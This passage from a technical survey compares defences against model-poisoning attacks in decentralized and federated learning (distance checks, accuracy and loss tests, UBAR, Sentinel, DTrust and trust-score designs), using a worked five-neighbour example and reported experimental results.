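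These results come from a looser filter than the one Fang and colleagues tested. Rangwala and colleagues set the starting factor at 2 and describe this as BALANCE's published default, but the BALANCE paper gives 0.3 for all its datasets. In the five-neighbour example, a factor of 2 makes the opening radius 10. D and F lie exactly 10 away, so the receiver would accept a complete reversal of its own model in the first round.

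SketchGuard's compression speeds up the BALANCE filter but does not stop attacks that the filter misses. When attackers placed their models at 0.8 times the acceptance radius, BALANCE accepted them, and test error reached 91 per cent both with and without SketchGuard.

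## Checking how an update changes accuracy

A distance check ranks E, the disguised poison, above C, the honest neighbour with unusual data. In an accuracy-difference check, the receiver instead runs the models on validation data (labelled examples it uses for testing) and rejects or weakens an update that lowers accuracy by more than a set amount.

Unlike Krum and similar rules, this check does not depend on agreement among neighbours, but it needs good data. In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026) combine such a check, which they call a trial function, with trust scores. They report that their methods work even when most participants are Byzantine.

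In the five-neighbour example, suppose the receiver's model gets 90 per cent of the validation examples right, B's 91 per cent, C's 84 per cent and E's 89.5 per cent. Suppose also that each model is a two-class linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and picks a class by the sign of the total. D reverses the sign of every parameter, which reverses every answer, so its model scores 10 per cent. F triples every parameter, which changes no answers, so its model scores 90 per cent.

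### Three ways to measure the difference

Let A(w) be the accuracy of model w on the validation data and R the rule that combines the models. For k neighbours, the receiver can calculate the drop in accuracy due to neighbour j in three ways:

| What the receiver compares | Drop due to neighbour j | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model and the neighbour's | A(wᵢ) − A(wⱼ) | k + 1 |
| The combined model without and with the update | A(R without j) − A(R with all) | k + 1, plus k + 1 runs of R |
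| Its own model before and after applying the update | A(wᵢ) − A(a × wᵢ + (1 − a) × wⱼ) | k + 1, or 2 for all neighbours together |

One evaluation means running a model on the whole validation set. With ten neighbours and 300 examples, the receiver makes 3,300 predictions per round.

Comparing the two models directly is the simplest method, and other neighbours cannot affect the result. With a cut-off of 2 points, the receiver accepts B, E and F and rejects C and D. However, the comparison measures how good the neighbour's model is by itself. A model trained on only three digits may score badly but still be useful in a combination.

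Comparing the combined model with and without the update measures its actual contribution, but colluding attackers can hide each other's effect. If three of five neighbours send the same poisoned model and the receiver uses plain averaging, removing one of them only reduces the poisoned share from 60 to 50 per cent. The effect of any single update also shrinks as the number of neighbours grows.

In the before-and-after version, the result depends on a, the weight of the receiver's own model. At a = 0.5, mixing in D gives (0, 0, 0), a model that has lost everything it learned. At a = 0.9, the mixture is (2.4, 3.2, 0), which gives the same answers as before, so D passes the check. The receiver can also apply all the updates at once and test the result. This takes only two evaluations but doesn't identify which neighbour caused a drop in accuracy.

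### Loss and accuracy per class

Accuracy measures only whether each answer is right. Most of these defences instead use loss, which also reflects the model's confidence and so can reveal damage before any answer changes. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If an update lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 on some example, the answer stays right, but the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

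F shows the difference clearly. Suppose the receiver's model is 90 per cent accurate and 90 per cent confident in every answer, and that B, C and E are also as confident as they are accurate. D is still the receiver's model reversed, and F is still the receiver's model tripled.

| | Receiver | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 91% | 84% | 10% | 89.5% | 90% |
| Loss | 0.325 | 0.303 | 0.440 | 2.083 | 0.336 | 0.661 |

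F has the same accuracy as the receiver but twice the loss, because tripling the parameters makes its wrong answers far more confident.

Loss has drawbacks too. It has no upper limit, so a single example with p = 0.0001 adds 0.046 to the average over 200 examples. It also falls during training, so a fixed cut-off that suits the first rounds will be too loose later. A cut-off of 2 accuracy points is easier to interpret.

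Measuring accuracy for each class can reveal damage that is hard to see in overall accuracy. If the data contain ten equally common digits and an update makes the model misread a fifth of the 3s, overall accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, while accuracy on 3s falls by 20. But 200 validation examples include only about 20 of each digit, so the 20-point drop has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 9 points. With ten neighbours and ten digits, the receiver makes 100 comparisons per round, and some will look bad by chance. Checking each class therefore requires a larger validation set or a cut-off that allows larger drops.

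### Error-rate and loss-based rejection

Security researchers were testing training data in this way before they tested model updates. Reject on Negative Impact, a method from 2010, removes training examples that make the resulting model worse. Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong extended the idea to updates in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), which appeared at a security conference in 2020. (Fang later led the work on BALANCE.)

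For each participant, the server combines the models with and without that participant's model and compares the two results on validation data. Error-rate-based rejection removes the c models that increase the error rate most, where c is an upper limit on the number of malicious participants. Loss-based rejection does the same with loss. A third version removes every model that either rule would remove. None of the three requires a model to do a minimum amount of harm before removing it, so they discard at least c models even when every participant is honest.

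The researchers simulated 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, training a simple classifier on MNIST digits. The server had 100 validation examples. The table gives the test error under attacks that the researchers designed against particular combining rules:

| Combining rule | Attack designed against | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-rate-based | Loss-based | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
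| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Rejection based on loss removed all the damage to the trimmed mean and the median. Rejection based on error rate barely helped the trimmed mean and made the median worse, probably because the validation set was small. Loss can reflect small changes, but with 100 examples the error rate can move only in steps of one percentage point. Removing one model in 100 changes very few predictions, so many models will tie and the server will discard some honest ones.

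Neither rule protected Krum. Krum adopts a single model, so removing any other model usually changes nothing. The masking problem is extreme here, because if the attackers send nearly identical models and the server leaves out the one Krum selected, Krum can select another, and the measured impact is close to zero.

The paper also considers a defence in which the server returns to an earlier model when the training error rises unusually. This would not have stopped the attacks, because the attackers poisoned every round and the error kept falling until training settled at a worse level. Comparing each round with the previous one detects sudden damage but can miss an attack that has slowed learning from the start.

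### How many validation examples a cut-off needs

The receiver estimates accuracy from a sample, so even two equally good models will usually get different scores. Let d be the share of examples that exactly one of the two models gets right, Δ the true difference in accuracy and n the number of examples. The standard error of the measured difference is

√((d − Δ²)/n)

If the two models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 6 per cent of examples, the standard error of the measured difference in accuracy is √(0.06/200), or 1.7 percentage points, with 200 examples and 0.55 points with 2,000.

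A cut-off of 2 points is unreliable in the first case. An honest model that is exactly as good as the receiver's will appear at least 2 points worse roughly one time in eight. With ten such neighbours, the receiver can expect more than one false alarm per round. A poisoned model that is truly 3 points worse will pass about 28 per cent of the time. With 2,000 examples, the false alarm rate falls below one in 5,000, and the poisoned model passes about 3 per cent of the time.

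To keep a cut-off t at least z standard errors from zero, the receiver needs about

n = z² × d/t²

For t = 2 points and z = 3, this gives 1,350 examples. To distinguish E from an equally good honest model, t would have to be 0.5 points, which requires 21,600 examples. Few participants in decentralized learning can set aside that many, and an attacker can make its model's disadvantage even smaller.

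The calculation assumes that the receiver tests both models on the same examples. If it used a separate sample of 200 for each model, the standard error would be 3 points, because one sample might be harder than the other. The receiver can compare losses in the same way, by subtracting one model's loss from the other's on each example. The standard error of the mean difference is then the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n.

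Repeating the test in every round helps only if the examples change. An honest neighbour whose model does badly on a fixed validation set by chance is likely to do badly on it again in the next round. Fresh samples let the errors average out over several rounds, although each test result is as noisy as before.

### Who supplies the validation data

In server-based federated learning, somebody has to give the server labelled data to test updates on, even though the method is meant to keep data local. Baltensperger (2023), in *A Secure Aggregation Protocol for Decentralized Federated Learning*, reviews two attempts to avoid this, PDGAN and FedInv, in which the server reconstructs artificial data from the participants' updates. PDGAN works only after several rounds of training, and Baltensperger questions whether reconstructing participants' data is compatible with the purpose of federated learning.

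A decentralized participant can test updates on data it already has, but this biases the test towards the kinds of examples it holds. C's accuracy of 84 per cent was measured on the receiver's examples. If C is a children's hospital and the receiver treats mostly elderly patients, that figure is weak evidence of C's usefulness for children, including the few whom the receiver treats.

Reusing training data adds another bias, because a model does better on examples it was trained on. Suppose the receiver's model scores 99 per cent on its training data and 90 per cent on new data. B's model was trained on neither set and scores 91 per cent on both. B's model is one point better on new data but appears 8 points worse on the training data, so the receiver would reject its best neighbour. Testing on data held out from training avoids this bias but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

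Poisoned validation data can do more harm than biased data. For example, in a validation set of 200 digits that includes twenty 3s, an attacker might relabel ten of the 3s as 8s, corrupting 5 per cent of the set. An honest model that recognises every 3 is then marked wrong on those ten, while a poisoned model that calls every 3 an 8 is marked wrong only on the other ten. If the models agree on all the other digits, their measured accuracy is the same, even though the poisoned model misclassifies every 3 and would score 10 percentage points lower on clean data.

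Several participants with separate validation sets are harder to mislead. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022), in *CELEST*, use this idea in a system that organisations train together to recognise malicious web traffic. In their poisoning defence, DTrust, each client keeps a small trusted dataset and tests every global model that the central server sends. It calculates

(current loss − lowest earlier loss)/lowest earlier loss

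and alerts the server if the result exceeds a threshold. The client also sends its trusted data. The server first confirms that the malicious samples are genuine, with tools such as VirusTotal, and that the model really has become worse on them. It then rebuilds the previous round's model without each client in turn. If the loss with a client is much higher than the loss without it, the server removes that client and its updates.

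This arrangement keeps routine overhead low because each client evaluates one model per round and the server runs the computationally intensive comparison only after an alarm. The server's checks also make it harder for a malicious client to frame an honest one with false data. The researchers acknowledge that fields such as image classification may lack independent tools for checking the samples.

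The test of DTrust used 30 simulated clients, made by dividing the traffic of two university networks. Five clients were malicious and sent enlarged updates to make the model treat a particular attack as harmless. Five honest clients held correctly labelled examples of that attack. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Attack that the malicious clients tried to hide | No poisoning | No defence | DTrust |
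|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Home-router attack | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Exploit of ThinkPHP, a web framework | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

DTrust detected the poisoning in fewer than four rounds in each case. But the enlarged updates caused a sudden, severe drop in accuracy, which is the easiest kind to notice. For slower attacks, Ongun and colleagues suggest that the server compare models that leave out a client's last several updates, not just its latest one. The defence also needs at least one honest client to have examples of what the attacker wants to hide.

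Some participants have no suitable labels. In *Zero-X*, Amara korba, Boualouache and Ghamri-Doudane (2024) describe connected vehicles that train an intrusion detector on normal traffic only. Roadside edge servers belonging to security operators validate and combine the vehicles' updates under a blockchain procedure called Proof-of-Accuracy. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, so a checker can measure its loss on normal traffic without labels. However, low loss on normal traffic does not show that the detector still recognises attacks. The vehicles also add random noise to their parameters for privacy, which may raise the loss of honest updates, so a loss cut-off has to allow for it.

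### Running the distance check first

When a defence uses both checks, it usually checks distance first, because that takes much less computation and the receiver can skip the accuracy check for any model that fails. One of the digit classifiers in Baltensperger's experiments has about 235,000 weights, so computing the distance between two such models takes about 235,000 subtractions and squarings. Running one of them on 300 images takes about 70 million multiplications.

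If an update must pass both checks and each has a fixed cut-off, the order affects only the amount of computation. The order can also change the result when a check keeps a fixed number of neighbours. Suppose the receiver wants the two nearest neighbours whose accuracy is at least as high as its own. If it checks distance first, it shortlists B and E, then drops E and keeps only B. If it checks accuracy first, only B and F remain, so it keeps both, even though F is 10 away.

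The designer also has to decide whether an update needs to pass both checks or only one. With a distance cut-off of 1.5 and an accuracy cut-off of 2 points, the results are:

| Neighbour | Distance | Change in accuracy | Must pass both | Must pass one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, honest | 0.37 | +1 point | Accept | Accept |
| C, honest, unusual data | 1.73 | −6 points | Reject | Reject |
| D, crude poison | 10 | −80 points | Reject | Reject |
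| E, disguised poison | 0.69 | −0.5 points | Accept | Accept |
| F, scaled copy | 10 | 0 points | Reject | Accept |

Requiring an update to pass both the distance check and the accuracy check keeps out F, which passes only the accuracy check, but it also rejects more honest updates. Suppose the two checks err independently and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest updates. Requiring both then rejects 9.75 per cent of honest updates, while requiring only one rejects 0.25 per cent. Requiring both also blocks more attacks. If an attack passes the distance check 40 per cent of the time and the accuracy check 30 per cent of the time, it passes both 12 per cent of the time and at least one 58 per cent of the time.

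These figures are optimistic because the errors are rarely independent. Unusual data tend to make a model both distant and less accurate on the receiver's examples, as with C. An attacker who knows about both checks will design its update to pass both, as E does. Adding the accuracy check therefore helps most against attacks designed to pass only the distance check.

A third option is to accept updates that pass both checks, reject those that fail both and weaken the rest. With a distance cut-off of 2, C would pass the distance check but fail the accuracy check, so the receiver would keep part of C's contribution. The receiver would treat F the same way, so it would also need to limit how far a weakened update can move its model.

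### UBAR

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, introduced UBAR, an early decentralized defence that combines the two checks. In each round, a participant takes these steps:

1. It exchanges models with its neighbours, draws a batch of its own training examples and calculates its loss and gradient on them.
2. It shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own by Euclidean distance. The length of the shortlist is ρ times the number of neighbours, where ρ stands for the honest share.
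3. It calculates the loss of each shortlisted model on the same batch and keeps those whose loss is no higher than its own. If none qualifies, it keeps the one with the lowest loss.
4. It averages the models it has kept, combines the result with its own model and applies its gradient step.

In the example, two of the five neighbours are honest, so ρ = 0.4 and the shortlist contains B and E. B's loss is lower than the receiver's and E's is higher, so the receiver correctly keeps only B, though by a narrow margin. Guo and colleagues used batches of 256 examples, for which the earlier formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 accuracy points. If the receiver compared accuracy on such a batch, E would pass in about 37 per cent of rounds and B would fail in about 26 per cent. Comparing losses would change these percentages, but the receiver would still make both kinds of error.

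UBAR needs to know roughly what share of each participant's neighbours are honest. Accounts differ on this, and the original paper is confusing because its abstract claims protection against "an arbitrary number of faulty nodes". But its discussion section states that each participant needs to know the honest share, and the algorithm takes ρ as an input. The value doesn't have to be exact, but UBAR assumes that the honest share is higher than ρ. In the experiments, ρ was 0.4 while malicious participants made up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the network.

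For a participant that has no estimate, Guo and colleagues suggest assuming a single honest neighbour, which reduces the shortlist to one model. This makes the loss check ineffective, which the paper does not discuss. If the shortlisted model has a higher loss than the receiver's, the rule for an empty selection reinstates it as the best on the shortlist, so the receiver accepts its nearest neighbour's model whatever that neighbour sends. More generally, UBAR always merges at least one model, even if every neighbour is malicious. A zero-trust version would need the option of rejecting every model and continuing alone for a round.

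Guo and colleagues tested UBAR on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 30 honest participants and a 40 per cent chance that any two participants were connected. All participants drew their data from the same distribution. The attackers sent random parameters, reversed the signs of their parameters, or observed other participants' models and designed a similar one that was hard to detect. With UBAR, even the worst-performing honest participant learned successfully in every case. When half the participants were malicious, all the other defences, including Krum and the median, failed against the sign reversal and the disguised attack.

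UBAR's combining step took 0.55 seconds per round, compared with 4.36 for Krum and 0.05 for plain averaging. Local training took only 0.04 seconds, so the checks accounted for most of the running time. Fang and colleagues object that UBAR has no theoretical guarantee that every honest participant will learn an accurate model. The evidence for UBAR is therefore experimental and covers only evenly distributed data.

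Later results suggest that this restriction matters. Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021) found that UBAR failed completely on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data when attackers sent random parameters. Their own method, *Basil*, drops the distance check. Participants train one after another around a ring, and each sends its model to the next b + 1 participants, where b is the largest number of attackers expected. If there are no more than b attackers, every participant receives at least one honest model. Each participant tests the models it receives on its own data, continues training from the best one and discards the others.

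Under the random-parameter attack with evenly distributed data, Basil was about 16 percentage points more accurate than UBAR, and it reached UBAR's best accuracy in about 100 rounds instead of 500. Part of this advantage comes from training in sequence, so the comparison does not show that accuracy checks work better without distance checks. Basil also needs participants to share some of their data when it is uneven. In the experiments, each participant anonymously shared 5 per cent with all the others, which many hospitals could not do.

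### Sentinel

UBAR either keeps a model or discards it. *Sentinel* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) proposes a three-step decentralized defence that can also weaken an update.

First, the receiver calculates the cosine similarity between each layer of its own model and the same layer of each neighbour's, and rejects neighbours whose average similarity is below a cut-off. Baltensperger, whose thesis describes the same method in more detail, set the cut-off at 0.5. If the example's three parameters form a single layer, this step removes only D.

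Second, the receiver tests the remaining models on a few hundred examples that it has held out from training. It averages each neighbour's loss over all the rounds so far, and does the same for its own model. The neighbour's weight is

exp(−max(neighbour's average loss − own average loss, 0)/own average loss)

and the receiver sets any weight below a second cut-off, also 0.5, to zero. A neighbour with the same loss as the receiver or a lower one gets a weight of 1. The weight reaches 0.5 when the neighbour's loss is 69 per cent higher, so the rule becomes stricter in absolute terms as training proceeds. At an own loss of 2.0, the receiver tolerates up to 3.39, and at 0.1 it tolerates only 0.169.

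With the losses from the earlier table and no previous rounds, B gets a weight of 1, E 0.97 and C 0.70. F's weight would be 0.36, so the receiver rejects it. Sentinel penalises C, the honest outlier, less than UBAR does, but still gives the disguised poisoned update more weight than C.

Third, the receiver shrinks any layer whose norm is larger than that of the corresponding layer in its own model. The text describes the scaling factor as the receiver's norm divided by the neighbour's, capped at 1, which would shrink a tripled model such as F back to the receiver's own. The algorithm printed in both the paper and the thesis inverts this fraction, apparently by mistake, which would leave F unchanged and shrink models that are already small. Anyone implementing Sentinel should follow the text.

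Feng and colleagues tested a network of ten participants, all connected to each other, for ten rounds on three image datasets, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment and a table of purchase records. One, five or eight of the participants were malicious. They mainly measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Sentinel did very well when data was evenly distributed. When attackers replaced 80 per cent of their model's weights with the value 1, its F1 score was at most 0.04 below that of plain averaging without attacks. When eight of the ten participants trained on random labels, Sentinel was the only defence to keep roughly its normal performance. In Baltensperger's experiments, attackers trying to make the model mistake one class for another succeeded on less than 2 per cent of the targeted MNIST images against Sentinel, and on as many as 97 per cent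 against Krum.

These results show that Sentinel rejects bad models, but they are weaker evidence that participants benefit from exchanging good ones. Each honest participant has 6,000 training digits of its own and, with eight attackers, only one honest neighbour. Baltensperger reports that without attacks almost all participants reached their final score on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST after the first round, so a defence that rejected every model it received might have scored nearly as well.

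Uneven data are a harder test. The table gives the F1 scores with no attackers at all:

| Dataset, unevenly distributed | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Krum | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.941 | 0.963 | 0.908 | 0.894 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.741 | 0.727 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.599 | 0.636 | 0.375 | 0.448 |
| Tweets | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.547 | 0.666 |
| Purchases | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.652 |

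On the three image datasets, Sentinel lowered participants' scores by 0.05 to 0.15 compared with plain averaging. It also did particularly badly under label flipping when the data were uneven. Feng and colleagues attribute this to both checks, because the similarity filter can mistake honest differences between participants for an attack, and the loss test undervalues participants whose data contain patterns that are rare elsewhere. They suggest adjusting both cut-offs to the variation among participants, but did not test this.

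Sentinel is also weakened by its use of each neighbour's average loss over past rounds. Averaging steadies a noisy measurement, but it delays the rejection of a neighbour that turns malicious after behaving well. Suppose the receiver's average loss is steady at 0.2 and a neighbour has matched it for nine rounds. In the tenth, the neighbour sends a poisoned model with a loss of 1.0. By itself, that loss would give the neighbour a weight of 0.02, and the receiver would reject the model. But the neighbour's average loss is only 0.28, which gives it a weight of 0.67, so the receiver accepts the model. The receiver rejects the next poisoned model, which raises the average to 0.35. After 99 honest rounds, the same neighbour could get 20 poisoned models accepted before its average crossed the cut-off.

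## Turning repeated checks into a risk score for each participant

One check is weak evidence about a sender. In the earlier example with 200 validation examples and a cut-off of 2 accuracy points, an honest neighbour whose model was exactly as accurate as the receiver's failed about one round in eight, and a poisoned model that was truly 3 points worse passed 28 per cent of the time. A risk score reduces these errors by combining the results of many rounds. Many designs keep a trust score instead, which is the same measure reversed.

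If the receiver tests on fresh examples each round and flags any neighbour that has failed at least five of its last ten checks, the chance of flagging the honest neighbour falls to 0.4 per cent and the chance of missing the malicious one falls to 3.4 per cent. But the evidence takes several rounds to build up, while a poisoned update does its damage in the round it arrives. The receiver therefore needs both the score and the check on each update.

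Repeating the check removes only errors due to chance. C, the honest neighbour with unusual data, scores 6 points below the receiver and will fail in nearly every round. E, the disguised poison, scores only half a point below the receiver and will usually pass, so more rounds will reinforce both mistakes.

### Putting the signals on one scale

Distance has no upper limit, and accuracy differences come in percentage points, so the receiver has to convert them to a common scale before combining them. One simple conversion is

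signal = 1 − measured value/(2 × cut-off)

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. A measurement exactly at the cut-off gives 0.5. With a distance cut-off of 1.5 and an accuracy cut-off of 2 points, the five neighbours get these signals:

| Neighbour | Distance signal | Accuracy signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, honest | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| C, honest, unusual data | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
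| D, crude poison | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E, disguised poison | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| F, scaled copy | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Averaging is risky because it lets F's perfect accuracy make up for a distance of 10. The receiver can avoid this by giving distance more weight, multiplying the signals, or adding a hard limit that no other signal can offset. None of these helps with C and E. E does better on both signals, so no choice of weights can put C ahead.

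Puppala's design for vehicle electronics, ZT-FL-CADE, uses both a composite score and hard limits. The score draws on the update's size and direction compared with others in the round, its effect on validation data, the state of the device, and its similarity to the device's previously accepted updates. The coordinator accepts an update that passes every hard limit and scores above 0.62, rejects one that scores below 0.45, and weakens those in between. If it applied these cut-offs to the averages in the table, without the hard limits, it would accept B and E, weaken F, and reject C and D.

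In simulated rounds without attackers, ZT-FL-CADE accepted 91.4 per cent of updates, weakened 6.1 per cent and rejected 2.5 per cent. When 20 per cent of the clients were malicious, it accepted 18.7 per cent of their updates and 88.9 per cent of those from honest clients. About one in 20 accepted updates was therefore malicious.

These figures come from synthetic data. Puppala does not give the weights of the four kinds of evidence, so other researchers cannot reproduce the score. The paper also reports inconsistent results for the baselines. With 20 per cent malicious clients, the model trained with ZT-FL-CADE detected 84.2 per cent of intrusions. The figure for plain averaging is 69.0 per cent in the results table but 61.2 per cent in the text, so the advantage of ZT-FL-CADE is either 15 or 23 percentage points. The figure for FedProx, a training method that keeps clients' models close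 to the shared one, is 74.8 per cent in the table but 68.1 per cent in the text.

### A trust score built from ratings

*When Zero-Trust Meets Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculates trust from a history of ratings. In each round, the server rates a client's behaviour as dissatisfied, neutral or satisfied. It keeps a running count of each rating and uses the counts as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different mixes of the three ratings are. The expected probability of each rating is its count divided by the total.

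After each round, the server multiplies all three counts by a forgetting factor of 0.9 and adds 1 to the count for the new rating. It then calculates

trust = (0.01 × dissatisfied + 0.14 × neutral + 0.85 × satisfied)/total count

The counts start from a prior of 2 each, multiplied by a prior weight. With a prior weight of 1, a client that behaves well for ten rounds and then turns malicious has this record:

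| Point in time | Dissatisfied | Neutral | Satisfied | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| After 10 good rounds | 0.70 | 0.70 | 7.21 | 0.72 |
| After 1 bad round | 1.63 | 0.63 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| After 2 bad rounds | 2.46 | 0.56 | 5.84 | 0.57 |
| After 3 bad rounds | 3.22 | 0.51 | 5.26 | 0.51 |
| After 4 bad rounds | 3.90 | 0.46 | 4.73 | 0.45 |

A cut-off of 0.5 therefore excludes the client only after its fourth bad round. In this algorithm, the server selects clients before the round begins and merges whatever they send, so all four poisoned updates enter the model. A receiver that checks updates on arrival can reject any update with a bad rating, whatever the sender's score.

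Zhang and colleagues don't specify how to rate an update. A designer could use a composite like the one above, rating an update "satisfied" if it scores over 0.62 and "dissatisfied" if it scores under 0.45. After ten rounds with the same results, E would have a trust of 0.72 and C 0.09.

### How much to forget

Forgetting limits how much credit a client can build up. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a client's trust falls below 0.5 after six bad rounds, however long its good record. Without forgetting, the trust of a client with 100 good rounds would not fall below 0.5 until the 70th bad round.

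Faster forgetting makes the score respond more quickly but also makes it less stable. With a factor of 0.5, a single bad round after ten good ones lowers trust from 0.85 to 0.43, so one chance error would exclude an honest participant. A single good round would then raise trust to 0.64, so an attacker could also regain trust quickly.

An attacker that knows the formula can avoid exclusion by poisoning only every third round. Its trust then settles between 0.54 and 0.60 and stays above the cut-off. The receiver could raise the cut-off to 0.6, but this would also exclude honest participants that fail a third of their checks, as those with unusual data could easily do.

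### Weakening, rejecting and readmitting

A score lets the receiver respond more gradually than by just accepting or rejecting an update. The receiver can multiply a sender's normal weight by the sender's trust score, or reduce the weight only when the score falls between two cut-offs, as ZT-FL-CADE does.

Readmission needs a higher cut-off than exclusion. Two good rounds raise the trust of the client in the table from 0.45 to 0.54, enough for it to return under a single cut-off of 0.5. If the receiver excludes senders below 0.5 but readmits them only above 0.6, the client needs five good rounds to return. Separate cut-offs also prevent a participant near the boundary from moving in and out every few rounds.

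A receiver can readmit an excluded participant only if it keeps collecting evidence about that participant. Under the server's selection rule, an excluded client sends no updates, so it cannot improve its ratings, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe how it could be readmitted. In decentralized learning, a receiver can continue to check an excluded neighbour's updates without merging them. These checks take as much computation as before, but they give an honest neighbour a chance to recover from a run of false alarms.

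### Limiting the damage from a trusted participant

If the receiver weights updates by trust score, an attacker can behave well long enough to gain influence, then do more harm when it turns malicious. Zhang and colleagues call this betrayal and respond by limiting the weight of every participant, including the most trusted.

They assume that any one of the selected clients may start adding random noise to its parameters. If client k has weight pₖ and adds noise of typical size σₖ, the damage term in their convergence bound is

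A₁pₖσₖ + A₂(pₖσₖ)²

where A₁ and A₂ are positive constants. The server finds the client for which this term is largest and chooses the weights that make the largest value as small as possible. This is a min-max problem. The weights must add up to 1, and the average trust, weighted by p, must be at least θ.

Suppose three clients have trust scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 and could all add equally strong noise. Without the trust requirement, the best solution is to give each a third of the weight, for an average trust of 0.67. Higher values of θ force the server to rely more on the trusted clients:

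| Required average trust, θ | Weight of client with trust 0.8 | Weight of client with trust 0.7 | Weight of client with trust 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 or less | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

If the most trusted client turned malicious at θ = 0.78, it would affect 80 per cent of the combined model. The protection therefore depends on keeping θ modest.

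Limiting a client's weight also requires limiting the size of its updates, because a client whose weight is halved can double its noise and do the same damage. The paper's noise formula makes σₖ inversely proportional to pₖ, so the product pₖσₖ would stay the same whatever weights the server chose. The optimisation makes sense only if σₖ is fixed, for instance because a distance check rejects noisier updates.

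Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits with a server and 50 clients, one of which attacked by adding noise. With the method, the training loss was lower than without a defence but higher than without an attacker. They report loss curves but no accuracy figures. They also did not compare their weights with equal ones, so the test does not show how much the optimisation contributes.

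### Other ways to keep the score

Other researchers have built scores for settings that range from a central server to direct exchange between neighbours. *AdaptiveShield* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) divides participants into groups with temporary servers and chooses one server at random each round to combine the models. In *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026), participants elect a leader for each round. In *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025), each participant scores its own neighbours without a coordinator. FedSAC, from *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), relies on a trusted server that receives updates by radio.

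| Design | Starting score | Treatment of old evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Trust of 0.33 | Loses 10% of its weight each round | Excludes clients below a fixed cut-off |
| AdaptiveShield | Not stated | Keeps its full weight in an average over all rounds | Removes participants whose risk is more than one standard deviation above the mean |
| SwarmShield | Not stated | Loses weight at a rate the paper does not give | Excludes participants whose trust is a set number of standard deviations below the mean |
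| Bouhaddi and Adi | Trust of 1, the maximum | Loses 30% of its weight each round | Weights neighbours by trust |
| FedSAC | Reputation of 0 | Keeps its full weight in a running total | Treats the lowest-scoring devices as malicious |

**AdaptiveShield.** The risk score combines two measures. The deviation index is the average distance from the global model over all rounds so far, multiplied by a scaling factor. The anomaly index is the share of rounds in which a clustering algorithm classed the participant's model as an outlier. With equal weights, the score is

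exp(0.5 × deviation index + 0.5 × anomaly index)

The anomaly index doesn't discount old rounds, so a past problem and a current attack can have the same value. At round 100, the index is 0.1 both for a participant flagged only in the first ten rounds and for one flagged only in the last ten. If they received bad ratings in those rounds and good ratings in all others, their trust under the Dirichlet score would be 0.85 and 0.30, respectively.

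To protect privacy, AdaptiveShield shuffles the parameters within each group, so it measures deviation for the group as a whole. An honest participant therefore shares the blame for any attacker in its group. Random regrouping each round spreads this blame among participants, but an honest participant can still be grouped with attackers often. In the tests, 100 participants formed ten groups. If ten of them were malicious, an honest participant would share a group with at least one attacker in about 63 per cent of rounds.

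The cut-off may also cause many false alarms. If honest scores followed a bell curve, about 16 per cent would lie more than one standard deviation above the mean in any round. The formula includes an adjustable margin that could prevent this, but the reported settings omit its value. AdaptiveShield also assigns lower learning rates to riskier participants, but this is a weak safeguard because an attacker training on its own device can ignore the assigned rate.

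In the reported tests, label flipping reduced accuracy on MNIST from 93.5 to 44 per cent without a defence, and AdaptiveShield restored it to 88 per cent. In another test, where attackers relabelled images of 5 as 8, overall accuracy was 77 per cent without the defence and 92 per cent with it. On CIFAR-10 photographs with label flipping, AdaptiveShield reached about 60 per cent, while BALANCE stayed below 40 and UBAR below 35.

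That comparison added noise for privacy, which lowered the accuracy of the other defences, and used a rotating server instead of direct exchange, so it does not show that AdaptiveShield would beat BALANCE in the setting BALANCE was designed for. Feng and colleagues also do not state what share of the participants was malicious. Their most useful result for score design comes from removing one component at a time. Replacing the moving cut-off with a fixed one lowered accuracy the most, and removing the anomaly index also clearly lowered it.

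**SwarmShield.** The leader groups participants by the similarity of selected layers and finds the centre of the main cluster. A participant's rating for the round is

1 − its distance from the centre/the largest distance of any participant

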